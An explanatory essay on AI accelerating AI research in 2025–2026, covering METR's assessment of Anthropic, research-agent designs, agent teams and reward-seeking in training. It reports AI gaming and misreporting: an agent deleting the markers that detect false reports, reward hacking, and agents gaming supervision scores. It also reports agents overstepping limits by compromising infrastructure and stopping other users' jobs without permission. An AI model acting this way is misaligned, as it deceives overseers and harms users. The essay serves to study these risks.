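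The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but were the only part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply describes METR's reasoning fairly, but it cannot settle the disagreement for people who cannot see that evidence. On the public evidence alone, 1.4 remains a reasonable estimate.

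### Training compute and the share due to AI

METR had Anthropic's internal figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but this could explain the acceleration only if compute had started growing faster. If compute triples in each of two years, it should add roughly the same number of points to the score in both. Growth that is steady over several years can still include one unusually large training run, so this finding is not enough by itself to answer Ord's point.

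METR then estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It called this a subjective judgement with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. The published reasons are mostly circumstantial:

- The acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time.
- Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.
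- Researchers said they were trying many more ideas. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement.
- Staff described early signs of autonomous research in several parts of model training, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts by itself.

The interviews also produced evidence against a high share for AI, since one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR thought that factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025. The 80% estimate is about what was keeping progress fast a year later, and most of the reasoning behind it is redacted.

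METR's two estimates together imply a progress multiplier. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The multiplier is about 1.3 if AI accounts for only half of that increase, or if its share is 80% but the pace is only 1.4 times what it was. These figures are slightly too low if AI was already helping before October 2025.

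### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers would have to be for the pace of progress to double. The calculation has three steps:

1. Software supplies only part of overall progress, so it has to speed up by more than a factor of two to double the total. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.
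2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and compute is no more plentiful than usual, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks it would need to be about 10 times.

Cotra found this surprisingly close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, which was about twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The 12-fold figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR considered it very weak evidence.

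The agreement also depends on the model used to convert uplift into faster progress. Under Greenblatt's rule, a 12-fold uplift makes research 3.9 times as fast, and overall progress about 2.5 times as fast if software accounts for half of that progress. Anthropic assumed in April that doubling the pace would take roughly a 40-fold uplift, which implies that a 12-fold uplift makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's conclusion, but also with a noticeably higher or lower one.

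### Bottlenecks

METR also looked for anything likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months. It found no evidence of significant limits on new algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Rodriguez reports that METR could not rule out much faster progress within six months.

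This finding is some evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments was already holding automated research back. If extra labour had stopped being useful without more experiments, Anthropic could hardly have doubled its pace by adding mostly AI labour. But the company's supply of compute was still growing, so the finding is little evidence about whether a software intelligence explosion could happen on a fixed stock of chips. It also cannot be used to estimate the returns to research, r, because either a single large increase in research effort or a self-reinforcing loop could have doubled the pace.

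### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could reach its own conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR said there were several things it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details about bottlenecks.

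Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

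Outsiders can therefore check some of the reasoning about the AECI, but not the 80% share or the findings on bottlenecks. Seeing the missing evidence might not settle these questions, since METR says that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

Bot Mutiny describes two further limits on the assessment. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of METR's team. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it had some incentive to be gentle with Anthropic. Its conclusion was still less reassuring than Anthropic's in August.

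### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

Whether progress has sped up by slightly less or slightly more than a factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. As Cotra explains, the version in force since July 2026 compares the current or expected pace with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. To meet the threshold, the increase must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against model theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time the threshold is met.

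In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version of the same risk report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

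The public statement was technically consistent with 1.97, but it suggested a clearer gap than the evidence supported, because an estimate this uncertain cannot show whether the true figure is above or below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Scripps News quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

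The choice of baseline could also affect the answer. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that Anthropic's progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, so Anthropic could have doubled its pace relative to METR's baseline without meeting the policy's definition.

In early November, Anthropic said in documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and its expectations for its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications but did not announce what it would do.

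### Evidence from other companies and measures

In November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record shows how well successive base models predicted unseen text from OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025.

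Standard scaling laws suggest that progress will slow. If each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the loss by 10%, a loss of 1 falls to 0.9 and then to 0.81, so the second step brings a smaller improvement than the first. The loss can fall much faster only if compute grows far more quickly than before or training methods improve.

The result makes it less likely that the acceleration is confined to Anthropic or comes entirely from models tuned to benchmarks. But the seven-fold figure is not a progress multiplier, because it does not separate AI's contribution from that of compute or human researchers, and better prediction may not bring a proportional improvement in research ability.

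Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) estimate from METR's latest results that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models can now complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase per year, compared with about 3.3 times under METR's old estimate of seven months. *METR Time Horizons* had already put the pace at tenfold when METR updated its tasks for 2026. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. That slowdown had not appeared by November, but the pace had not clearly risen above tenfold either. The time horizons are therefore stronger evidence for the acceleration that Epoch AI found than for a further one during 2026.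 However, they cover only public models, and METR's AECI estimate rose when METR added unreleased ones.

METR's new tests also included work that requires judgement, and models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and thought much more work was needed to understand them.

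Designing a useful evaluation is part of AI research, so this is a direct example of work that AI could not yet take over. It supports the sceptics' argument that success on easily checked tasks exaggerates how much of the research cycle AI can automate. But benchmarks can also miss progress. METR points out that scores on mathematics benchmarks have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve some of the field's most famous open problems.

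### Forecasters who changed their minds

Several researchers had expected much less acceleration in 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having all its employees work four times as fast.

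Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. After METR's assessment, he said he had been seriously wrong and called the assessment a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Rodriguez reports that Shlegeris now puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, and calculated that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

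Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his views because he had already expected a substantial acceleration. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, placed a speed-up of this size in early 2027, so METR's estimate put events a few months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

These revisions show how far the assessment differed from what informed people expected, but they don't independently confirm it, because they are responses to the same report. Cotra, for one, had not seen the redacted evidence. The shortest forecasts also require the speedup to keep growing beyond a doubling, which a single year of faster progress cannot establish.

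### A 14-day wait

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to announce a small attempt to slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

The effect depends on how much each new model speeds up research. Suppose a new model arrives every eight weeks and makes research 10% faster than the last one did. Researchers would have to use the older model for two of those eight weeks, which would reduce their output by a little over 2%. If each new model instead doubled the speed of research, the same wait would reduce their output by about an eighth.

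## 2025 to 2026: how the systems that do AI research are built

The models that speed up AI research work inside very different systems. Some systems send a model thousands of separate requests and discard most of the answers, while others give it a task and let it work for days. Knowing who sets a system's objective, who checks its results and what carries over between rounds helps to show whether it is closer to a service or an agent. Recursive improvement is a separate question, because Wu and colleagues' definition also requires the improved system to be better at improving.

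### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It improves computer programs by something like selective breeding. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function, which runs any new version and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It takes some earlier versions from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
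2. A Gemini model suggests a change to the code.
3. The evaluation function runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The database keeps the new version if it looks promising.

An ordinary program runs this loop and determines each next step. The model handles one request at a time with fixed weights, and only the database carries over between rounds.

AlphaEvolve made one routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini, so the gain fed back into the system that produced it, although it did not improve AlphaEvolve's search loop. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and the feedback as taking months.

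### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues published the Darwin Gödel Machine in the same month. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin version uses tests instead.

It starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold that can run commands and edit files. In each round, a fixed program picks an agent from an archive and shows it a record of the coding problems it failed to solve. The agent proposes and makes a change to its own scaffold. The new version takes a coding test and joins the archive if it still works. The archive keeps weaker versions too, because some of them lead to better ones later.

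After 80 rounds, the best agent could fix 50% of the real software faults it was tested on, up from 20%. The agents had given themselves better tools for editing files, for example, and had learned to write several solutions and choose between them. The underlying model never changed, so the whole gain came from the scaffold. A run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

There is some evidence that the agents also became better at improving themselves. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and the results were worse than when improved agents modified themselves. But people had written the test and the rule for choosing which agents to develop, and the agents could not change either.

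The test was also open to cheating. The researchers asked one agent to stop falsely reporting that it had used a tool. The agent instead removed the markers that the test used to detect false reports and got a perfect score without solving the problem.

### AIDE²

Weco AI makes a research agent called AIDE, which writes machine learning programs, tests them and builds on the best ones. In AIDE², an outer loop rewrites the agent itself. In *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, Jiang describes AIDE² as an experimental system that selects improvements under fixed evaluation budgets.

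Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that the system worked eight days without human help and produced a better research agent than the one Weco's experts had tuned by hand for two years. Weco chose between versions using scores the agents could not see. Reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure, fell from 63% to 34%.

The 90-fold ratio of two years to eight days probably overstates the speed-up, because the experts would have done other work in those two years. Beating their version also doesn't show that the new agent is better at improving agents. Weco could test that by having the old and new agents each run the outer loop from the same starting point, with the same budget, and comparing their progress. Wu and colleagues conclude from their survey that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce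 later ones. They do not think any study has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### Coding agents at Anthropic

The coding agents that AI companies use internally have more freedom within a task. A researcher describes what is needed, and the agent reads files, writes code, launches experiments and responds to the results. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

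Anthropic measures how much work it delegates to AI on a scale from Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL5, it finds a problem, decides what to do about it, tests a solution and puts it into use with no person in the loop. The 26% of research that Claude led in August was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. They show how people and AI divided the work, but a task that Claude led may have mattered much less than one that a person led.

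People also decide which subjects the agents work on. In one week in July, safety work received about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research, compared with 6% of the computing power used for all AI research. The true shares may be higher. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

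### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The intern is a level of ability more than a single system with its own workspace and long-term projects. Researchers launch coding agents, often several at once, and those agents can launch others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using agents that would cost an outside customer more than $600 a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. The agents' total running time overtook the staff's working time in June, and by mid-August it equalled 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

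The figure has since risen from about half a day at the start of the year to nearly six days, according to Inc. Russia's description of a November letter from AISI. Running time is a poor measure of output, because an agent that watches a training run overnight adds many hours but may do very little. Watching runs is also one of the uses that grew most.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text. This measure probably understates planning, because a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence. Agents were especially good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. One team has stopped holding its regular sessions to help researchers with such problems.

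The agents' success rate rose between January and July, but among the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI did not separate the intern's effect on research speed from other factors. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than ever before, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal.

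A more capable model can help train an even more capable successor, so the loop does exist at this level. It works through a new training run, which people have to approve, rather than through an agent that rewrites itself.

| System | Trained model | Scaffold | Whole assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Answers separate requests | Fixed search loop, close to a pure service | People choose the problem and write the scoring program |
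| Darwin Gödel Machine | Unchanged from round to round | Agent that edits its own code inside a fixed loop | People choose the test and the selection rule |
| AIDE² | Works through the research agent | Agent that an outer loop rewrites | People set up the scores and the budget |
| Anthropic's coding agents | General model that can work for hours | Agents with assigned tasks | People direct the work, and AI monitors the agents |
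| OpenAI's research intern | General model that can do some tasks lasting days | Agents that can start other agents | People set priorities and judge results |

The models in the lower rows have more freedom to choose their own steps, but in every row the objective comes from people.

### What people still decide

The AISI primer found the same at AI companies in general, where people still set priorities and judge results. METR's autumn assessment likewise found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions by itself. Work is divided similarly in ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, in a sample of about 400,000 coding sessions, people usually made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the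 subject.

This division exists partly because AI is still poor at judging its own results. A researcher told Der Spiegel (2026) that open-ended self-improvement could stop after its first loop if the AI could not judge whether its output was good or bad.

People can also stop the work, though stopping one part has a limited effect on the rest. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model. The number of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the restrictions limited work on Astra much more than they reduced the total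 amount of research.

AISI warns that each generation of AI will shape the next more strongly as AI does more of the work. It is therefore important to know which designs companies will prefer as research gets faster, because a company could keep formal control of its priorities while leaving more and more of the important decisions to its AI systems.

### General models and small specialists

All five systems use general language models, but a system can have a general model at its centre and specialised ones around it. Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia argued for this design in *Small Language Models Are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). Most requests an agent sends to its model are narrow and repetitive, such as putting a result into a fixed format. A developer could record these requests, group the similar ones and fine-tune a small model for each group.

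Belcak and colleagues estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They thought small models could handle 40% to 70% of the requests in the three open-source agents they examined. If all requests initially cost the same, and 60% were moved to models 20 times cheaper, the total cost would fall by 57%.

Small models are less suitable for deciding what to try next. AlphaEvolve did worse when its developers used only a small model. It normally combined a fast model, which produced many suggestions, with a larger one that produced better ones.

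Faster research could make specialised models more or less attractive. Suppose it takes three weeks to fine-tune and test one, and it becomes obsolete when the next general model arrives. The specialist is useful for 21 weeks if general models arrive every 24 weeks, but for only five if they arrive every eight, which may not justify the work. But research agents could also do the fine-tuning, and if they cut the three weeks to two days, a specialist would again be useful for most of the period between general models. Companies would then have a strong general model and a changing collection of cheap specialists, which is much closer to Drexler's services than a general model alone.

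### One agent or a team

Copies of a general model can also divide work without specialising. Google's *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team that had the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. The study later grew to 260 configurations and still found that coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks, as Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen note in *Worse Together* (2026).

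Messages use up part of a team's budget, and each agent sees only part of the problem. These drawbacks are worth accepting when agents can work at the same time, but not when most of them would be waiting for another to finish. AI research includes both kinds of work. Fifty agents could test fifty ways of ordering the training data, but tracing the cause of one failed training run usually means following clues one after another. Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experiment choice was closer to the second kind, and splitting the work between two copies of a model doubled the cost for no clear gain.

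As AI gets faster, a team of agents saves less time on a given task. If a task takes one agent ten hours and five agents three, the team saves seven hours. If every agent becomes ten times faster, the team saves only 42 minutes, which may not be worth the extra computing cost. Large teams will then be most useful on problems that would still take a single agent a very long time. OpenAI used many agents to get its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

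### How teams of agents fail

Copies of the same model tend to make the same choice, which can be a problem when they share resources. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that can send jobs to two services, A and B. The group completes the maximum of eight jobs if at least six agents choose A and at least two choose B. If all nine conclude from the same evidence that A is better, they complete only six. If each agent instead chose independently at random, with the best possible probability of choosing A, they would complete 7.4 on average.

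All five models in the study left some capacity unused. For four of them, the researchers compared groups whose members all saw the same random number with groups whose members each saw a different one. With two of these four, agents chose each service about equally often overall in both cases, but the groups with different numbers did markedly better because their members no longer all moved together.

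Paliskara and colleagues tested agents serving different users, including researchers who shared a fixed amount of computing overnight. There was not enough computing for every job, so the agents had to work out which jobs were most important. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent serving every researcher achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not.

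Larger teams did worse partly because a smaller share of their agents did anything. When teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per trial. Trials with this interference usually had better overall results than trials of the same scenario without it, so a company that judged its agents only by total output might come to favour it.

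Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every team size. In teams of four and eight, a lead told to rank jobs by value did better than the single agent that served everyone. But in a related test, where agents had to merge code changes before a deadline, telling the Opus 5 agents the priority order worked about as well as appointing a lead. A written list of priorities may be enough if the main problem is that nobody has ranked the jobs.

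### Safety problems that nobody owns

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied teams whose members all had the same task, which is closer to how an AI company would use such teams. In one test, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

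The program could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to know whether a team of agents would balance safety and cost differently from a single agent.

The teams had one manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases on average than a single agent's program. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with the two weaker models. In another test, on recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the difference was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points. A model's general ability, or its behaviour in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide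 to how safely a team of its copies will act.

On the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it once they knew. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the safety gap. The agents were mostly following their instructions, which gave each of them a part of the program to write and made none responsible for the whole. On the news task, the same behaviour accounted for some of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

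Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a document of safety requirements. The study covered only Claude models and used the single agent's choice as the standard. Even so, the result gives reason for caution about Drexler's proposal for independent critics. A critic that checks one component can miss a fault in the whole system, and several critics can each assume that another will deal with it.

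One remedy, a written list of priorities, lets bounded services work together without giving any of them a broader goal. Another, a lead with authority over the whole project, is more like an agent because it has an outcome to protect and can choose how to protect it. But its authority can still end when the project does, and a company could give the job to a person if the work were slow enough for a person to follow.

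### The cost of human review

As AI gets faster, checking its work takes up a larger share of a project's time. Suppose a project needs ten hours of AI work followed by ten hours of human review. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 11 hours instead of 20, and no further increase in AI speed could bring the total below ten. Cutting the review to two hours as well would bring the total down to three.

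The pressure is stronger if the AI can start the next project while a person reviews the last one. The company still finishes one project every ten hours after the speed-up, as it did before, because the reviewer has become the limit. Cutting the review to two hours then raises output fivefold.

A company can shorten the review by trusting the AI more. It might read only a summary, check one result in five, or let the agent proceed unless something seems wrong. The agent then makes more of the decisions the reviewer used to make and can run longer without stopping. This is a more specific version of Gwern's economic argument for agents, and the argument gets stronger whenever the AI speeds up more than the review does.

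The harm from shorter reviews depends on what they miss. Suppose one project in ten contains a serious fault, and a ten-hour review catches 90% of these faults while a two-hour review catches half. In 100 hours, one reviewer could finish 10 projects with full reviews and let through 0.1 serious faults on average, or finish 50 with short reviews and let through 2.5. The shorter reviews could be worthwhile if the faults only waste computing time, but a terrible choice if they weaken the safety of the next model.

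Companies already delegate work to AI according to how easy it is to check. In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that engineers tended to hand over tasks that were easy to verify, unimportant or boring. Most said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work.

By August 2026, Anthropic's agents were producing far more than people could read. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agents took it, and that month it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system picked out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of those, or one in 2,000.

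AISI's November letter warns that once AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies have to use other AI systems to check them, and any errors those systems miss can affect later generations of models. It also says that AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results could slow progress, which would leave people judging more of the results for longer.

### When automatic checks favour services

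The company in the example could instead replace eight hours of human review with an equally reliable automatic check. It would get the same three-hour project without trusting the AI any more than before. The system could produce a candidate, submit it to the check and stop, as AlphaEvolve does, without needing to understand the project's purpose or make decisions for the reviewer.

A reliable check also makes weaker and more specialised systems useful. Suppose a small model solves a problem 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent and a test always recognises a correct answer, 60 attempts give it a 95% chance of success. Without the test, someone would have to examine the attempts by hand, so a more capable agent would save a lot of time. The same speed-up can therefore favour bounded services where checks are reliable and easy to run, and autonomous agents elsewhere.

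Systems can learn to pass a check without doing the work. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studied thousands of attempts by three leading models to speed up code for chips and improve algorithms. It compared the score the agents could see with their performance on separate tasks, because an agent can raise that score while its performance on the other tasks stays the same or gets worse.

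Anthropic had the same problem when its agents studied how a weak model could supervise a strong one. It removed the correct answers from the agents' workspace and scored their predictions on a separate system. The agents still found ways to do well on the mathematics and coding data without using the supervision they were supposed to study. Limiting how many times they could submit predictions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

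Scoring many attempts can mislead researchers even if no agent cheats. Suppose a thousand versions of a program are equally good, but random error moves their scores up or down by about one point. The highest scorer will appear more than three points better than average. With only ten versions, it will appear about one and a half points better. To find out whether the winner is really an improvement, researchers have to test it again on new data, which uses more of the computing power that automatic checking was supposed to save.

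This limits how much research can be done as bounded services. Automatic checks work well for a routine that has been made faster and must still give the same output. They work less well for a training method that might fail on larger models, and badly for deciding whether a research question is worth asking.

### Drexler's later account

Drexler's *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes the loop as a gradual removal of obstacles throughout research. His best historical example is automatic differentiation, which calculates how each of a network's parameters should change during training. Researchers used to work out these calculations by hand for each kind of model. Once software such as Theano did this for them, many more people could build and train neural networks. The software made research faster and let researchers try more ambitious ideas, although it did not design anything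 or improve itself.

Drexler expects many small improvements of this kind to reinforce one another. Better experiment tracking, for example, helps researchers learn from past work, and faster training lets them run more experiments. Amdahl's law applies here too, so removing one bottleneck brings only a modest gain, but he thinks removing all of them would be revolutionary. He sides with those who expect automation to reach the slow steps, and he believes research tasks will eventually be automated comprehensively, with only the timing uncertain.

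Drexler now gives general language models a central place because they can understand requests, use tools, review results and help train other models. But *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* treats coordinating tools as one more task, so a set of systems can have general ability even if no single tool does. If the set can produce a focused tool whenever someone needs one, he is willing to call the whole set artificial general intelligence.

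This fits how AI research worked in 2026 better than the older picture of one program rewriting itself. Improvements passed between companies' models, scaffolds, training code and staff, and even the Darwin Gödel Machine changed only one part of the system. Drexler was also right that research could speed up while people still chose its direction.

Drexler is less convincing on why the coordinating task should stay bounded. He argues that open systems, which people can steer, are as useful in practice as a single autonomous agent and less risky. That is plausible where automatic checks are reliable, because a person can then steer without slowing the work down. But in the example with ten hours of review, the system that people steer takes 11 hours, compared with three for the one they mostly trust. For his argument to hold in such cases, either the checks must improve or companies must have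 a reason to accept the delay.

The outcome he expects depends partly on what developers choose to build, and he does not claim that they will automatically choose the safer design. In a footnote, he mentions the view that today's spread-out research will almost inevitably collapse into one powerful, opaque agent, and says that "strenuous, intelligent, and (in my view) probably adequate effort" is opposing it. Developers also may not notice if an agent develops aims that nobody assigned to it.

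## 2025 to 2026: whether research agents acquire lasting goals

An agent that spends a day improving a training recipe has to keep the same aim all day, remember why it rejected earlier ideas, and perhaps repair a broken tool before it can continue. None of this requires it to keep pursuing that aim after handing in the recipe. A lasting goal is one that still affects what a system does after the task is over, or that leads it to do worse now in return for something later.

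Suppose the agent has an hour left. It can finish tuning and submit a recipe that scores 90, or it can spend the hour changing the company's shared code so that later copies of itself get more chips, and submit a recipe that scores 85. If the change has nothing to do with its instructions, making it would be strong evidence of a lasting goal. Choosing the higher score would be much weaker evidence against one, because an agent with a lasting goal might also seek high scores so that people keep using it.

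The length of the tasks a model can complete reveals little about its goals, because it could reach a time horizon of a month even if every goal it had ended when it submitted its work. Researchers can learn more by changing one condition and checking whether the model still pursues the same aim. If an agent returns to yesterday's aim only because its scaffold saved a file of notes, deleting the file will stop it. If the aim comes back in a fresh session, on an unrelated task and without notes, it probably comes from the trained model. Researchers can also keep the task the same and change what the model expects to be rewarded for.

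### How varied training could favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to come before a high score. A coding agent might score well because it works out what the user wants, knows a trick that suits one set of tests, or works out what the grader will check. If all three earn the same score, the score doesn't show which one produced it. The behavioural selection model, described by Redwood Research, predicts which pattern will spread based on how well each pattern leads to behaviour that training reinforces and how likely it was to begin with.

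Varied training can help a general habit catch up with a narrow one that starts out more common. Suppose a company runs 10,000 practice attempts, and every 1,000 attempts in which a habit can succeed make that habit twice as common. A trick that works in only one environment starts out in 1 attempt in 10,000, and reward-seeking in 1 in 5 million. If all the practice takes place in that environment, both double ten times, so the trick ends up in about 10% of attempts and reward-seeking in only 0.02%. If the company divides the practice evenly among ten environments, the trick doubles once, to 0.02%. Reward-seeking can succeed in all ten, so it still doubles ten times and also reaches 0.02%.

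*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a mathematical toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be for it to dominate. Each tenfold drop in the starting frequency multiplies the diversity required by roughly the same factor.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Measuring these pressures gives researchers a common way to test arguments about why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative. The aim is to find which pressure spreads a bad trait, so that developers can remove the cause.

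Related work borrows an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970. In its simplest form, a trait spreads in proportion to its covariance with success. If a trait appears in a share p of attempts, and attempts with it score d more on average than those without it, the covariance is:

p × (1 − p) × d

This is 0.05 for a trait that appears in half of all attempts and adds 0.2 to the score. If the same trait appears in 1% of attempts, the value is about 0.002, so a rare trait spreads slowly at first even when it is just as useful.

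A trait can also spread without being rewarded itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a very simple system that chooses from a fixed table of actions. The reward depended only on a hidden measure of each action's quality, yet traits that tended to accompany high quality became more common and those that tended to accompany low quality became rarer. If none of the actions had a trait, its frequency could not change.

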